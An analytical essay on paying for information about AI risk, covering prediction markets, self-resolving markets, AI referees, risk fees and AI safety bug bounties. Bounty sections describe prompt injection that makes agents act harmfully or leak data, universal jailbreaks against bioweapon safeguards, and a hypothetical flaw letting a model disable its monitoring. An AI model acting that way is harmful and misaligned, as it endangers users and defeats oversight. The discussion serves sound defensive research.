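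*Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) avoids some of these problems by comparing markets that used Hanson's logarithmic market maker with markets in which participants could trade only with one another. The market maker produced more accurate forecasts, especially on questions with little activity. Overcoming Bias' *Elite-Only Financial Markets* gives the sample as 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions, from a tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran between 2011 and 2015. Because the market maker is subsidized, this comparison is better evidence for subsidies than any correlation between volume and accuracy.

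### Covid markets worth $8,000

Kalshi's weekly Covid-19 markets addressed an important question and were of a kind that experts had recommended, but they averaged only $8,000 each. A skilled forecaster who captured a twentieth of that sum would have earned $400.

Asterisk reports several big misses. In one market, people bet on whether Germany would have more than 35,000 COVID cases in a week at the end of December 2021. A week before the Omicron variant arrived, the price was 3%, but cases did exceed 35,000. No hospital system or public health agency seems to have adopted the markets as a source of information.

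A single miss at 3% proves little, since events with a 3% chance sometimes happen. The $8,000 figure was also not unusually low for Kalshi. The median contract in Bürgi and colleagues' data had $8,982 staked on it, although they counted individual contracts while Asterisk counted markets. But in the Covid case, public importance did not bring in money. Millions of people had reason to care about the answers, yet the markets were about as thin as those on much less important subjects.

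More money would not necessarily have prevented the misses. Two of Polymarket's largest markets concerned Iran in February 2026. A week before the end of the month, traders put the chance of American strikes by month's end at 17%, and the chance that Ali Khamenei would be out of power at 1.9%. Both happened. Few people knew about the military plans, and those who did had strong reasons to keep quiet.

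Companies have had similar trouble with markets among their own staff. According to a passage quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Prediction Markets “Fail” To Mooch*, many questions that matter to executives interest few employees, and few know anything relevant. Such markets can end up with no trades or a misleading price. Microsoft responded with an automated market maker. An AI laboratory that set up an internal market on its own safety would probably face the same shortage of traders.

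### Forecasting for reasons other than money

People sometimes forecast very well for little or no pay. Manifold's prices are well calibrated, and in one comparison of forecasts for the 2022 American midterm elections it did better than traditional prediction markets. Metaculus, where nobody bets, scores slightly better than Manifold on accuracy and has produced well-calibrated forecasts for more than ten years. It can also give early warnings. An Asterisk essayist who later worked for Metaculus learned about Covid-19 from it in February 2020, early enough to cancel a trip.

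A good forecast does not always need a large crowd. *Crowd Prediction Systems* found that small groups of carefully selected forecasters did best, and that markets were no better at identifying these forecasters than polls that asked participants for their probabilities. *The Wisdom of Large and Small Crowds* points out that a small market may benefit from having fewer uninformed traders to distort the price, but that informed traders also have less to gain there and may not bother to collect information.

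Several motives take the place of money. Manifold ranks its users by their profits and shows them charts of their accuracy. One successful trader, quoted by Rasooly and Rozzi, called doing well there "somewhat of a badge of honour". Users could also donate their winnings to charity, and they cared about what those donations were worth. In April 2024, Manifold announced that it would soon cut the value of donated mana by 90%. Over the following week, the number of donations to the most popular charity fund rose more than a hundredfold.

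Emile Servan-Schreiber and colleagues concluded in 2004 that an accurate market needs motivated, knowledgeable traders, whether or not they bet real money. Consistent with this, traders removed the planted errors about as quickly from busy play-money markets as from busy real-money ones. If an overseer's questions can be answered from public evidence, recruiting a good group of forecasters may be cheaper than subsidising a market.

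These motives work best when information takes little effort to get. A volunteer can read the news, think for an hour and post a forecast, then do the same for dozens of other questions. The investigation in the running example costs $2,000 and would reduce a forecaster's expected squared error on one question by about 0.0007. Averaged over a hundred questions, the reduction is 0.000007, which would be too small to notice on any leaderboard. An accuracy ranking, like a cash payment based on accuracy, therefore gives little credit for weak evidence about rare events.

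Even a forecaster who had seen the warning sign would appear to have been wrong nine times out of ten when raising the alarm, which makes it harder to become famous for a single correct warning. Some people would investigate anyway because they care about the danger. They would not need a market reward, but they might still need someone to cover the $2,000.

Reputation is an even weaker reward for secret information. People have to put their names to their forecasts to earn it, but an employee who reveals a laboratory's secrets usually wants to stay anonymous. An account under a false name can build a good record, but its owner cannot use that record to get a better job.

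An employee worried enough to act without a reward could still use a thin market to send a warning. In the markets Rasooly and Rozzi chose, $2 was enough to raise a price by 5 points, and much of the increase would probably have lasted for weeks. But the effects of the researchers' random trades lasted just as long, and anyone watching the price would have had no way to tell a warning from a random trade.

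## Long waits and outcomes that cannot be settled

A trader who corrects a price usually has to leave money with the platform until the question resolves, when that money could earn interest elsewhere. The question in the running example resolves within a year, but many important questions about AI take ten years or more.

### Prices that traders leave alone

Suppose a trader believes an event has probability q, the question resolves in T years, and money elsewhere earns interest at a yearly rate r. A dollar invested elsewhere grows to G = (1 + r)^T dollars over that time.

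A Yes share bought at price p pays q on average, while the same money would have grown to pG. The trader therefore buys only if the price is below

q / G.

A seller puts up 1 − p for a No share that pays 1 − q on average, while the money would have grown to (1 − p)G. The trader therefore sells only if the price is above

1 − (1 − q) / G.

The trader leaves any price between these limits alone. *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* (Page and Clemen, 2013) derived the same limits in terms of beliefs. The range is always 1 − 1/G wide, but if the trader thinks the event is unlikely, nearly all of it lies above the trader's belief, q. Waiting therefore discourages traders from correcting overestimates of unlikely events far more than underestimates.

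In the running example, with interest at 4%, the employee who has seen the warning sign stops buying at 9.6 cents instead of 10, and the expected profit falls from $200 to $181 in today's money. The investigator who finds nothing believes the probability is 1.1% and would sell only above 4.9 cents, so the price stays at 2 cents.

Over ten years the effect is much larger. Suppose a contract on an unlikely AI disaster costs 8 cents, and a trader believes the probability is 2%. To sell, the trader puts up 92 cents and expects to get back 98 cents a decade later, a gain of 6 cents. At 4% interest, the 92 cents would have earned 44 cents. This trader would not sell below 34 cents, and even someone who is certain the disaster is impossible would not sell below 32 cents. A buyer at 8 cents gives up only 4 cents of interest, so anyone who puts the probability above 12% still has a reason to buy.

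The trader could sell the No share early at a higher price, a possibility that Page and Clemen's model leaves out. But the buyer would face almost the same wait, so this works only if news arrives or the buyer is more patient than the trader.

In data from 1,787 markets, Page and Clemen found that, as expected, prices were reasonably accurate close to the deadline but leaned towards 50% when the event was further off. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) gives the example of a Polymarket contract on whether Jesus would return in 2025. For months, a bet against it cost about 96 cents and offered a profit of about 4.2% for most of a year's wait. The price of 4 cents for a bet on his return therefore did not mean that traders thought it had a 4% chance.

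Gebele and Matthes treated each price as a probability multiplied by a discount for waiting. They estimated the discount from contracts whose price stayed close to a dollar. Among contracts above 90 cents, prices tended to be further below the true probability when resolution was further away, and the discount explained between 48% and 88% of this pattern. The estimates may be somewhat high, because traders may have had real doubts about some of the contracts.

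### Paying interest on bets

If a platform pays traders the interest they could earn elsewhere, the range of prices that they leave alone disappears. Polymarket offers 4% a year on positions in certain markets, paid from its own treasury. Kalshi has listed a rate of 3.5% on cash and open positions, and the broker Interactive Brokers has listed 3.13% on forecast contracts. Polymarket and Kalshi can change their rates at any time, so a trader considering a ten-year bet cannot count on them. Even with 4% interest, a trader who could earn 6% elsewhere would leave the disaster contract alone at prices up to roughly 20 cents.

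Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, tested the remedy in 400 simulated markets, each with ten traders run by OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The true probability was 5% or 95%, and every trader received a free, fairly accurate hint about it. Traders could put money they did not bet into a safe investment returning 4% or a risky one averaging 10%.

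| Time to resolution | Interest on bets | Average price error | Share of wealth in the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days | No | 2.0 points | 75% |
| 2 years | No | 2.8 points | 17% |
| 2 years | Yes | 2.1 points | 62% |

Paying interest removed about 83% of the loss of accuracy, but the loss was small even without it. A standard theory, adapted to the experiment, had predicted an error of about 6 points. The larger effect was on how much money traders were willing to commit. Maresca had excluded cautious traders, who mostly stayed out of the market in pilot runs, so participation in real markets might recover less.

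Interest on the money tied up in a contract does not cover the cost of research. In the running example, it would raise an outsider's expected earnings from about $18 to the original $22, while the investigation costs $2,000. Interest mainly helps people who want to sell an overpriced contract, because they have the most money tied up.

Paying interest only on selected markets could make the others worse. A trader who holds equal numbers of Yes and No shares in a selected market can earn the interest with little risk, and may then demand a higher return to bet in other markets. Gebele and Matthes raise this possibility but did not find clear evidence of it in recent data.

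A platform can also return some of the money early. On Polymarket, a trader who has bet against two of three mutually exclusive outcomes is sure to win at least one of the bets, so the platform lets the trader exchange them for a dollar and a bet on the third outcome. Gebele and Matthes found that near-certain prices were closer to a dollar in markets with this feature. It would not solve the problem with the ten-year disaster question. If the sponsor split the question into one outcome for each year and one for "no disaster", each year's price could be overstated by less, but the errors could still add up to the same total.

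### When winning is worthless

Paying interest cannot fix a bet on human extinction, because nobody could spend the winnings. Someone who believes extinction has a 90% chance has no reason to buy Yes shares at any price. They may want to sell them, since No shares pay in every future in which they are alive. If traders gave up no returns by waiting, sellers would push the price to zero whatever they believed. If the question ran for ten years and money elsewhere earned 4% a year, they would stop selling at 32 cents. Any price between zero and 32 cents could therefore persist, and nobody could learn anything about the risk from it.

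A disaster that leaves survivors distorts the price less. Suppose a dollar would be worth half as much to a trader after the disaster. A trader who believes the probability is 10% will then pay at most about 5.3 cents for a Yes share, ignoring interest. An insurer that would need money more after the disaster would pay more than 10 cents. The safety incident in the running example would do $1 billion of damage, which is too little to change what a dollar is worth to most traders, so its price would hardly be distorted.

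One remedy is to pay the pessimist in advance. The economist Caplan (2017) published the terms of a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI has ended the world before 2030. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan reports a second bet with the same deadline, in which he paid $250 for a promise of $500.

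Such a bet is also a loan. If the world survives, Yudkowsky will have paid about 5.5% a year above inflation, and anyone who could earn more than that elsewhere should accept the terms even if they think AI is harmless. The break-even chance of doom is 50% for a borrower who could earn nothing above inflation, 35% for one who could earn 2% above it, and 6% for one who could earn 5%. We can therefore infer little about the borrower's belief from the terms unless we also know what return they could earn on the money.

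The lender also has to trust the borrower for 13 years, and a borrower who expects the world to end has little reason to save. If the lender demands a deposit as security, the borrower loses the benefit of early payment. Two people with public reputations can accept these terms, but anonymous traders would find accepting them much harder.

### Nearer events and conditional questions

A sponsor can instead ask about a proxy, a nearer event whose probability should rise and fall with the danger. The safety incident in the running example could serve as a proxy for something worse. *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* sets four requirements for a workable contract. People must be able to check the outcome objectively, the data must keep appearing in the same form, traders must not be able to manipulate the result, and enough people must care about the question to trade.

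The essay recommends official employment statistics, which meet the first three requirements. It rejects questions about whether AI "caused" something, because nobody can observe what would have happened without AI. It also warns against relying on a company's voluntary disclosures, and this is a serious problem for questions about accidents inside laboratories. The questions that are easiest to settle may therefore have little to do with the dangers that worry an overseer.

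Correcting a weak proxy also earns little. The reward grows with the square of the error, so evidence that moves a proxy by 2 points earns one-sixteenth as much as evidence that moves it by 8. In the running example's order book, the expected profit would fall from $200 to $12.50. A proxy can even be inversely related to the outcome it stands for. A small accident might make a catastrophe less likely by prompting new rules, and a model capable of hiding its intentions might cause no small accidents at all.

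Conditional questions are meant to connect the danger to a decision. A sponsor might ask how likely an incident is if a regulator delays a model's release, and how likely it is if the regulator does not. The platform cancels and refunds all bets on the question about the option the regulator does not choose. If the chance of a delay is only one in ten, the $200 profit on the delay question falls to $20 on average, and traders' money is tied up either way.

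A conditional market's predictions can also mislead. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) gives the example of a health measure that politicians will adopt only if many people are dying. The market could then predict more deaths with the measure than without it, even if the measure works. In the same way, a regulator might delay only the most dangerous models, and a market could make delay look harmful. Choosing between the options at random would remove this distortion, but few regulators would be willing to decide at random whether to release a dangerous model.

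### A market that settles itself

Some questions never get an agreed answer. A model may behave well for years without anyone being able to establish whether it was aligned, meaning that it really had the goals its developers intended. Srinivasan and colleagues designed a market for such questions. It is a form of peer prediction, in which a sponsor pays people according to how their reports compare with other people's. Their preferred version works as follows:

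1. The sponsor posts a starting estimate. Forecasters arrive one at a time, and each takes part once. Each forecaster sees all the earlier forecasts and reports a new probability.
2. After every report, the market closes with a small, fixed probability. Nobody knows when reporting whether they will be the last.
3. The last forecaster's probability becomes the reference, which takes the place of the outcome.
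4. The last k forecasters receive a flat fee. The sponsor pays everyone else according to how much closer they brought the forecast to the reference.

If a forecaster changes the estimate from p to q and the reference turns out to be R, the payment is

b × [R × ln(q/p) + (1 − R) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))].

This is the logarithmic market maker's payment, averaged as if the event had probability R, the last forecaster's estimate. It equals b times the reduction in cross-entropy, a measure of how badly a forecast matches R. With b at $10,000, a forecaster who raises the estimate from 2% to 10% receives $843 if the last forecaster says 10%, but loses $513 if the last forecaster says 2%.

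The obvious way to cheat is to mislead the last forecaster. In one of Srinivasan and colleagues' examples, a forecaster believes the probability is 49% but could claim to have evidence for 99%. If the next forecaster knows little and acts as the reference, they will also say about 99%, and the first forecaster will score better by lying than by telling the truth. The design therefore scores people only against someone at least k places later, when enough independent evidence should have arrived to outweigh a false report. The random closing serves a related purpose. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) describes the last trader as extremely powerful and points out that they cannot plan to use this power, because they learn too late that they have it.

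### When honesty pays

Srinivasan and colleagues proved that honest reporting is an equilibrium if k is large enough and five assumptions hold:

- Forecasters are rational and indifferent to risk, and all of them know this about one another.
- They start with the same beliefs about how evidence relates to the truth.
- Each piece of evidence leads to a different probability, so later forecasters can work out what earlier ones saw.
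- Given the truth, one forecaster's evidence is independent of another's.
- Everyone's evidence is at least somewhat informative, and no possible finding is too rare.

Several of these assumptions are doubtful for questions about AI. For example, specialists and superforecasters may not start with the same beliefs, and testers who run similar checks on one model will often find or miss the same fault.

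The required number of forecasters can also be large. Suppose each has evidence as strong as that from the $2,000 investigation in the running example, but independent of everyone else's. Under Srinivasan and colleagues' formula, it takes 47 later forecasters to guarantee that no false report shifts the expected reference by more than one percentage point from the reporter's honest belief. Their evidence would cost $94,000 in total. The formula gives a worst-case bound, so fewer might be enough in practice.

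The proof also assumes that people already have their evidence. If they first have to pay for it, everyone, including the last forecaster, may repeat the starting estimate of 2%, and then nobody earns anything from the scoring rule. This is also an equilibrium, because an investigator who finds the warning sign and reports 10% loses $513 if the others go on repeating 2%. In an ordinary market, the investigator's payment would depend on what actually happened, even if everybody else ignored the warning.

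Uninformed forecasters who trust earlier reports cause the opposite problem. Someone who has investigated nothing could raise the estimate to 10% and collect $843 if the others repeat it. Srinivasan and colleagues leave costly information to future work and call for experiments. *Carroll Mechanisms* adds that opening the market to everyone would be tricky. For example, a person with many accounts could make an early forecast and then also supply the reference.

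*Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes settling questions with evidence that the traders submit. The market draws the winning answer at random, with better-supported answers more likely to win. Traders therefore bet on the answer they expect the submitted evidence to favour, which may differ from the one they believe is true, and they may withhold evidence that would hurt their bets. The designers try to limit how much a trader can gain by withholding it.

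### AI models as referees

When a question does have an answer, AI models could reduce the cost of finding it. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) gave GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B the same search results and asked them to settle 1,189 Kalshi questions whose answers were already known. None of the three was among the strongest models available in 2026.

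The best single model was right 82.4% of the time. A vote weighted by the models' confidence raised this only to 83.4%, because the models tended to make the same mistakes. Letting them debate reduced accuracy to about 76%, since a confident but wrong model often persuaded one that had been right. On the 47% of questions where all three agreed with high confidence, they were right 97.9% of the time. Kota suggests settling only those questions automatically and sending the rest to people.

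Even a 2.1% error rate would matter for rare events. If the models reversed 2.1% of correct Yes answers and 2.1% of correct No answers, a question with a true probability of 2% would resolve Yes about 4% of the time. In an honest market it would trade at about 4 cents, and half of that price would come from the models' mistakes. At the weighted vote's 16.6% error rate, the price would be about 18 cents, and the profit from the warning sign would fall from $200 to about $89.

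Stronger models would probably make fewer mistakes. But the test could measure accuracy only because Kalshi had already settled every question. For a question such as whether a model is aligned, we have no answer to check the referees against, and referees with similar training might share the fault they are looking for.

### Charging developers for risk

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a scheme in which neither the experts nor the government has to wait for a disaster to find out who was right. The government would insure against disasters too large for any company to pay for. Developers of models above a certain size would pay a compulsory fee for each training run, based on the estimated risk. Insurance against extinction would be meaningless, since nobody could pay a claim, but the fee would still work as a tax on risk.

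The government would get the risk estimates by regularly surveying independent experts and the developers themselves, perhaps every year. It would pay them using the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which respondents give their own answer and predict how others will answer. The method rewards answers that prove more common than respondents predicted. If they expected 10% of the group to choose "above 5%" and 20% did, that answer would earn a bonus. Honesty is an equilibrium when respondents expect most of the others to be honest. Trout argues that larger payments would encourage more research.

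This scheme, unlike a market, ties the money to the importance of the question. If the fee equalled the expected damage, the warning sign in the running example would raise the fee by $80 million. A small part of the fees could pay for thousands of $2,000 investigations. Trout recommends spending the revenue on AI programmes in the public interest, especially safety research, but does not specifically set any aside for the forecasters.

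The same $80 million gives a developer a strong reason to understate the risk. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee, and ensuring that most respondents are independent experts. Developers could still agree to give low estimates for one another, so Trout would fine collusion and reward people who report it. Trout would also bar respondents from surveying the experts beforehand, because the method depends on respondents not knowing what the others will say.

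The survey might still miss a danger that only one person has discovered. The method works best when respondents can treat their own view as a clue to what others think. An employee who is the only one to have seen a warning sign knows that few others will give the same answer, and may earn more by repeating the accepted estimate.

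## Bounties for flaws in AI systems

A sponsor can offer a bounty to learn about a danger that only one person has found, and can pay it without waiting for an accident or asking what others think. But the searcher has to do the work before knowing whether it will be rewarded.

### What a search is worth

The searcher's expected profit is

chance of finding a flaw × chance of being first × chance of acceptance × prize − cost of the search.

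*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016) explains that only the first person to report a flaw gets the reward. In *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (2024), the cost of searching includes the time it takes to understand the system and set up an attack, and the income the searcher could have earned elsewhere. This cost can be negative for people who enjoy searching.

Suppose the $2,000 investigation in the running example looks for a flaw that an outsider can demonstrate, such as a way for a model to disable its monitoring software. The company offers a $25,000 bounty. The investigator has a 10% chance of finding the flaw, a 60% chance of reporting it before anyone else, and an 80% chance that the company accepts the report. The expected payment is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.8 × $25,000, or $1,200, which is $800 less than the search costs. The investigator would need a bounty of about $41,700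 to break even.

A lone searcher who was certain of acceptance would need only $20,000. Under the V-shaped scoring rule, the sponsor had to risk $245,000 to pay for the same investigation. The bounty is so much cheaper because it pays for the warning sign itself, whereas the scoring rule pays its large sum only if the incident then happens. But this works only when a searcher can show the warning sign and the sponsor can check it. (An employee who already knows about the flaw has no search to pay for, but may risk a career by reporting it.)

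### Why a bounty pays in one direction only

A bounty pays nothing for the nine in ten searches that find no flaw, so it gives nobody a reason to correct an estimate of danger that is too high. A sponsor cannot easily change this, because a report of a failed search looks much the same whether the search took three weeks or three minutes. If the sponsor paid for such reports, people would submit them without searching.

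*Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* suggests that the sponsor plant a flaw and pay whoever finds it, which gives people more reason to search. In the paper's model, one planted flaw is enough. The planted flaw could also help the sponsor tell whether people searched when nobody reports a real flaw. If many people find the planted one, the sponsor knows that they searched, but any real flaws may still be harder to find.

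### What the AI companies offer

In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for dangers that do not count as ordinary security holes. Much of it concerns agents, AI systems that act on a user's behalf. A report qualifies if text written by an outsider makes someone's agent take a harmful action or leak private information at least half the time. The programme also covers agents taking forbidden actions at scale on OpenAI's website, leaks of the company's proprietary information, and ways around account restrictions.

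The programme excludes jailbreaks, which are ways to get a model to answer requests it is meant to refuse. OpenAI considers other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a specific remedy. The rules quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* give the reason: "The goal of this program is to reward for bug fixes".

OpenAI runs private bounty programmes for jailbreaks that could help someone make a biological weapon. The *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, a single prompt that defeated the safeguards on all ten test questions. A team that needed several prompts could win $10,000. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the test to five questions and promised $25,000 only to the first complete success, with smaller awards at OpenAI's discretion. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme ongoing and doubled the top prize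 to $50,000. Participants must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. With the chances in the example above, a $50,000 prize would be worth $2,400 to the investigator, just enough to justify the search.

Anthropic's programme for model safeguards also started by invitation. In August 2024, *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* announced rewards of up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks against an unreleased safety system. The next year, *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced an increase in the maximum to $25,000. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a later maximum of $35,000. It also reports that Google pays up to $20,000 for flaws in its AI products but excludes jailbreaks.

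Anthropic has published more about its bounty results than most. Its *Constitutional Classifiers* describes a bounty on a prototype system that screens conversations for dangerous scientific knowledge. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. None got all ten, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks*, which gives the reward as $15,000. If one participant had won it, the prize would have come to about $5 per hour of the group's work.

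The failure to find a universal jailbreak is informative because Anthropic published the number of hours spent. If finding one took 1,000 hours on average, the chance of finding none in 3,000 hours would be only about 5%. This assumes that all hours were equally useful, which is wrong if many people tried the same ideas. The result also applies only to the system tested. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 people took part and four teams shared $55,000. One team passed every level with a universal jailbreak, and another did so with a borderline one.

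### What larger prizes buy

AI bounties are too new to show how searchers respond to larger prizes, but ordinary software bounties have a longer record. Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, analysed more than 3,800 monthly observations of programmes on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for other organisations. They estimated an elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2 at the median, so doubling the reward would bring in roughly 10% to 20% more valid reports. They concluded that money is not most searchers' main motive. But their data did not include the severity of the flaws, so they could not tell whether higher rewards brought reports of more serious ones.

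Google's experience suggests that they can. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, studied what happened after July 2024, when Google raised its maximum reward for flaws in its most important systems from $31,337 to $101,010. They compared the following six months with the previous eighteen:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward per flaw | $1,507 | $4,175 |
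| Flaws found per month | 35.4 | 48.3 |
| Flaws found per month in the most important systems | 0.33 | 3.33 |

The overall elasticity was about 0.2, close to the HackerOne figure. For the most important systems it was about 7, but that estimate is based on only about 26 flaws and could be as low as 2. Multiplying the averages suggests that Google's monthly bill rose by about $148,000, or roughly $11,500 for each additional flaw. That is expensive for minor flaws, but cheap if a few of the additional ones could have caused a disaster.

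Wang and colleagues distinguish people who come across flaws while using Google's products from professionals who search for flaws for a living. The first group needs enough money to make writing a report worthwhile, and offering them more changes little. Professionals can switch to harder targets when the pay covers the work. After the prize increase, existing participants found more of the important flaws, and a few very productive newcomers joined, but the number of newcomers did not rise significantly. The large response is consistent with the old prize having been too low for many professionals to take part.

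The increase in rewards may not have caused all of the change. When Wang and colleagues left out flaws in Google's cloud products, the rise in the total disappeared, although the rise in important flaws remained. Some of the professionals may also have come from other companies' programmes, which would benefit Google but not increase the total amount of searching. For an overseer, the evidence supports offering large prizes for a few serious flaws rather than raising every reward.

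### When reports became cheap

A prize also attracts people who have found nothing, and AI has made it easy for them to write a convincing report. Bugcrowd, another bounty platform, reported that the number of submissions waiting for review had risen by 334% in three weeks (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026, *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*).

The maintainers of curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data, tried several ways of stopping worthless reports. According to LWN, the lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, asked people to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Banned users could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little, but the project ended its bounty in January 2026.

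Curl kept receiving reports after it stopped paying for them. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that about twice as many were arriving as in 2025, but the worthless ones had largely disappeared. About 15% or 16% of reports identified a confirmed vulnerability, at least as high a share as before the flood, and nearly all the reports showed signs of AI use. In May, Willison (2026) quoted Stenberg as saying that curl was receiving more than one report per day, most of them long and detailed. AI models had improved at around the same time as the bounty ended, so we can't tell how much each change contributed to the better quality.

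Good reports also take time to handle. At a 15% confirmation rate, someone has to review six or seven reports to find each vulnerability, and then fix it. The Internet Bug Bounty, which had paid out more than $1.5 million since 2012, stopped accepting submissions in March 2026. HackerOne said that AI was expanding discovery and that the balance between finding flaws and being able to fix them had changed (quoted in Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*). The pause also cut off funding for Node.js's bounty program (*Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*). Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, suspended its payments because of the number of reports produced with AI (heise online's *Due to AI*).

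SecurityWeek reported that Google cut some rewards for flaws in its Chrome browser but still expected to pay more across its programmes than the record $17.1 million it paid in 2025. Google also asked for short reports with concrete proof that a flaw exists, in an announcement quoted by Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*.

Developers can also run the AI tools themselves. Commenters on Stenberg's post pointed to Mozilla, which fixed 271 defects in a new version of its Firefox browser after getting access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. A company that can do this before releasing its software has less reason to pay outsiders to find the same defects.

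AI makes investigations cheaper but also attracts more competitors. Suppose it cut the cost of the investigation in the example from $2,000 to $200, but so many more people joined that the chance of being first fell from 60% to 10%. The expected payment from the $25,000 prize would also be $200, so the investigator would only break even.

### Levermore's case for trying safety bounties

In a 2023 report for the think tank Rethink Priorities, Patrick Levermore argued that bounties for dangerous behaviour in AI systems were worth a trial. Levermore did not expect individual submissions to make a system much safer. The main benefits would be vivid examples that persuade policymakers, a way of spotting talented testers, and a check on auditors and company staff who might have reasons to judge a model leniently.

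Levermore set out three designs:

| Design | Prizes | Estimated budget |
|---|---|---|
| An independent body pays anyone who shows that a model has a dangerous ability | $1,000 to $1 million | $500,000 |
| A laboratory invites examples of bad behaviour and a panel judges them | $100 to $10,000 | $50,000 |
| About 20 vetted testers spend a week with a laboratory's private systems | Up to $100,000 | $260,000 |

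The budgets exclude one and a half to several months of staff time. Levermore preferred the independent design because precise criteria and large prizes should attract the best people. This design also suits an overseer, because much of the benefit of finding a dangerous ability goes to the public, and a company has little reason to pay for that part. A government or a philanthropist could set the prize according to the potential harm.

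The closest precedent was discouraging. In 2022, OpenAI's ChatGPT Feedback Contest drew 1,500 entries for 20 prizes of $500 in credits, or about $7 per entry. One researcher told Levermore that OpenAI's researchers had learned nothing valuable from the entries, and mainly blamed the contest's design. Levermore also cites HackerOne's total prizes of about $50 per registered user as evidence that bounties attract people cheaply. But fewer than 1% of accounts had ever earned a cash prize, so the low figure may mainly reflect how easy it is to register.

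Levermore himself had doubts about running such schemes permanently. Developers can often patch a software flaw quickly, but a fault in an AI model may go unfixed until the next version. As models become more capable, testers might produce something dangerous, and he recommended reviewing that risk annually. A bounty could also reduce public knowledge if people who would have posted a worrying example online sold it to a company that kept it secret. Levermore did not compare bounties in depth with other uses of the same money, such as paying auditors, so the report makes a better case for an experiment than for a large programme.

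### Narrow scope, secrecy and reviewers' time

The companies have since expanded their programmes, but *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* argues that the rules still discourage searchers. By its count, OpenAI's public safety programme had rewarded only six reports, and the average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. (The post dates the programme to July 2025, eight months before OpenAI's announcement.) It considers the most likely explanation to be that the systems are already mostly robust, but adds that too few people may know about the programme, or that OpenAI may be avoiding payments. OpenAI does not publish which reports it accepts or why, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

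The post also objects to the rule that a flaw must work half the time. An attacker can try again, so a method that works one time in ten has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. The rule does save reviewers work, because they have a 97% chance of seeing a flaw that works half the time within five tries, but need about 60 tries for a 95% chance of seeing one that works one time in twenty. A company could shift that work to the reporter by asking for a record of many attempts. OpenAI's detailed rules, as quoted in the post, already allow less reliable flaws if they are high-impact and the researcher can show that they were not a fluke.

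Limited reviewing time is a good reason to exclude trivial jailbreaks, such as those that make a model swear, but a weaker reason to exclude serious flaws that nobody knows how to fix. A company that runs a bounty to get flaws fixed may have no use for a report of such a flaw, but an overseer deciding whether the model should be available at all would want to see it.

Secrecy has a similar drawback, because if a searcher signs a non-disclosure agreement, wins the prize and says nothing, the public estimate of the risk does not change. There are good reasons not to publish a working method of getting an AI system to help with a biological weapon, but a company can still publish the number of participants, the hours they spent and how many succeeded, as Anthropic did for its prototype. Levermore recommended settling the disclosure policy before a contest starts, because the company may not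 like the results.

Inviting only selected people saves a great deal of reviewing. Public programmes on HackerOne involve 3.5 times as many searchers as private ones on average, but receive about ten times as many invalid reports, according to Sridhar and Ng. However, restricting invitations may also exclude someone who would have found the flaw.

Oyama and colleagues modelled this trade-off as a race between honest researchers and attackers to find the same severe flaws. Rules that make it harder to take part drive away some researchers but not attackers, who never use the platform. In their main example, the number of expert researchers falls from about 26 to 9. The sponsor has fewer reports to review, but attackers find more of the flaws first. The rules benefit the sponsor only if reviewing is burdensome enough, and the more a breach would cost, the greater that burden must be. A sponsor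 might not notice the harm, because each remaining researcher finds more flaws.

The rules are meant to stop worthless reports, but the model leaves those reports out, so it cannot show whether the rules are worthwhile overall. It does suggest, as a cautious test, that a rule has certainly helped if it saves more on reviewing and prizes than the number of valid severe reports it loses multiplied by the cost of a breach. In the running example, the warning sign represents $80 million of expected damage. No plausible saving in reviewing time would make up for losing that report, though a company that would pay only a small part of the damage might disagree.

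### Deposits and graded prizes

A deposit can discourage worthless reports without deterring many serious ones. Cantina, a platform listed by Oyama and colleagues, takes a deposit with each submission, keeps it if the report is spam, and returns it if the report was made in good faith. Suppose a junk report has a one in a thousand chance of winning $25,000. Its expected payout is $25, so a $50 deposit makes submitting it unprofitable. A serious researcher with an 80% chance of acceptance would lose only $10 of the deposit on average, even if the platform kept it after every rejection. An entry fee would be worse because everyone would pay it before searching, including the nine in ten who find nothing.

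Deposits exclude some people, such as those without ordinary bank accounts. They also don't reduce the volume of good reports that now burdens curl. Other platforms limit how many reports a newcomer can submit or give more freedom to people with a good record. These limits most affect a first-time reporter, who may be the only person to have noticed a particular danger.

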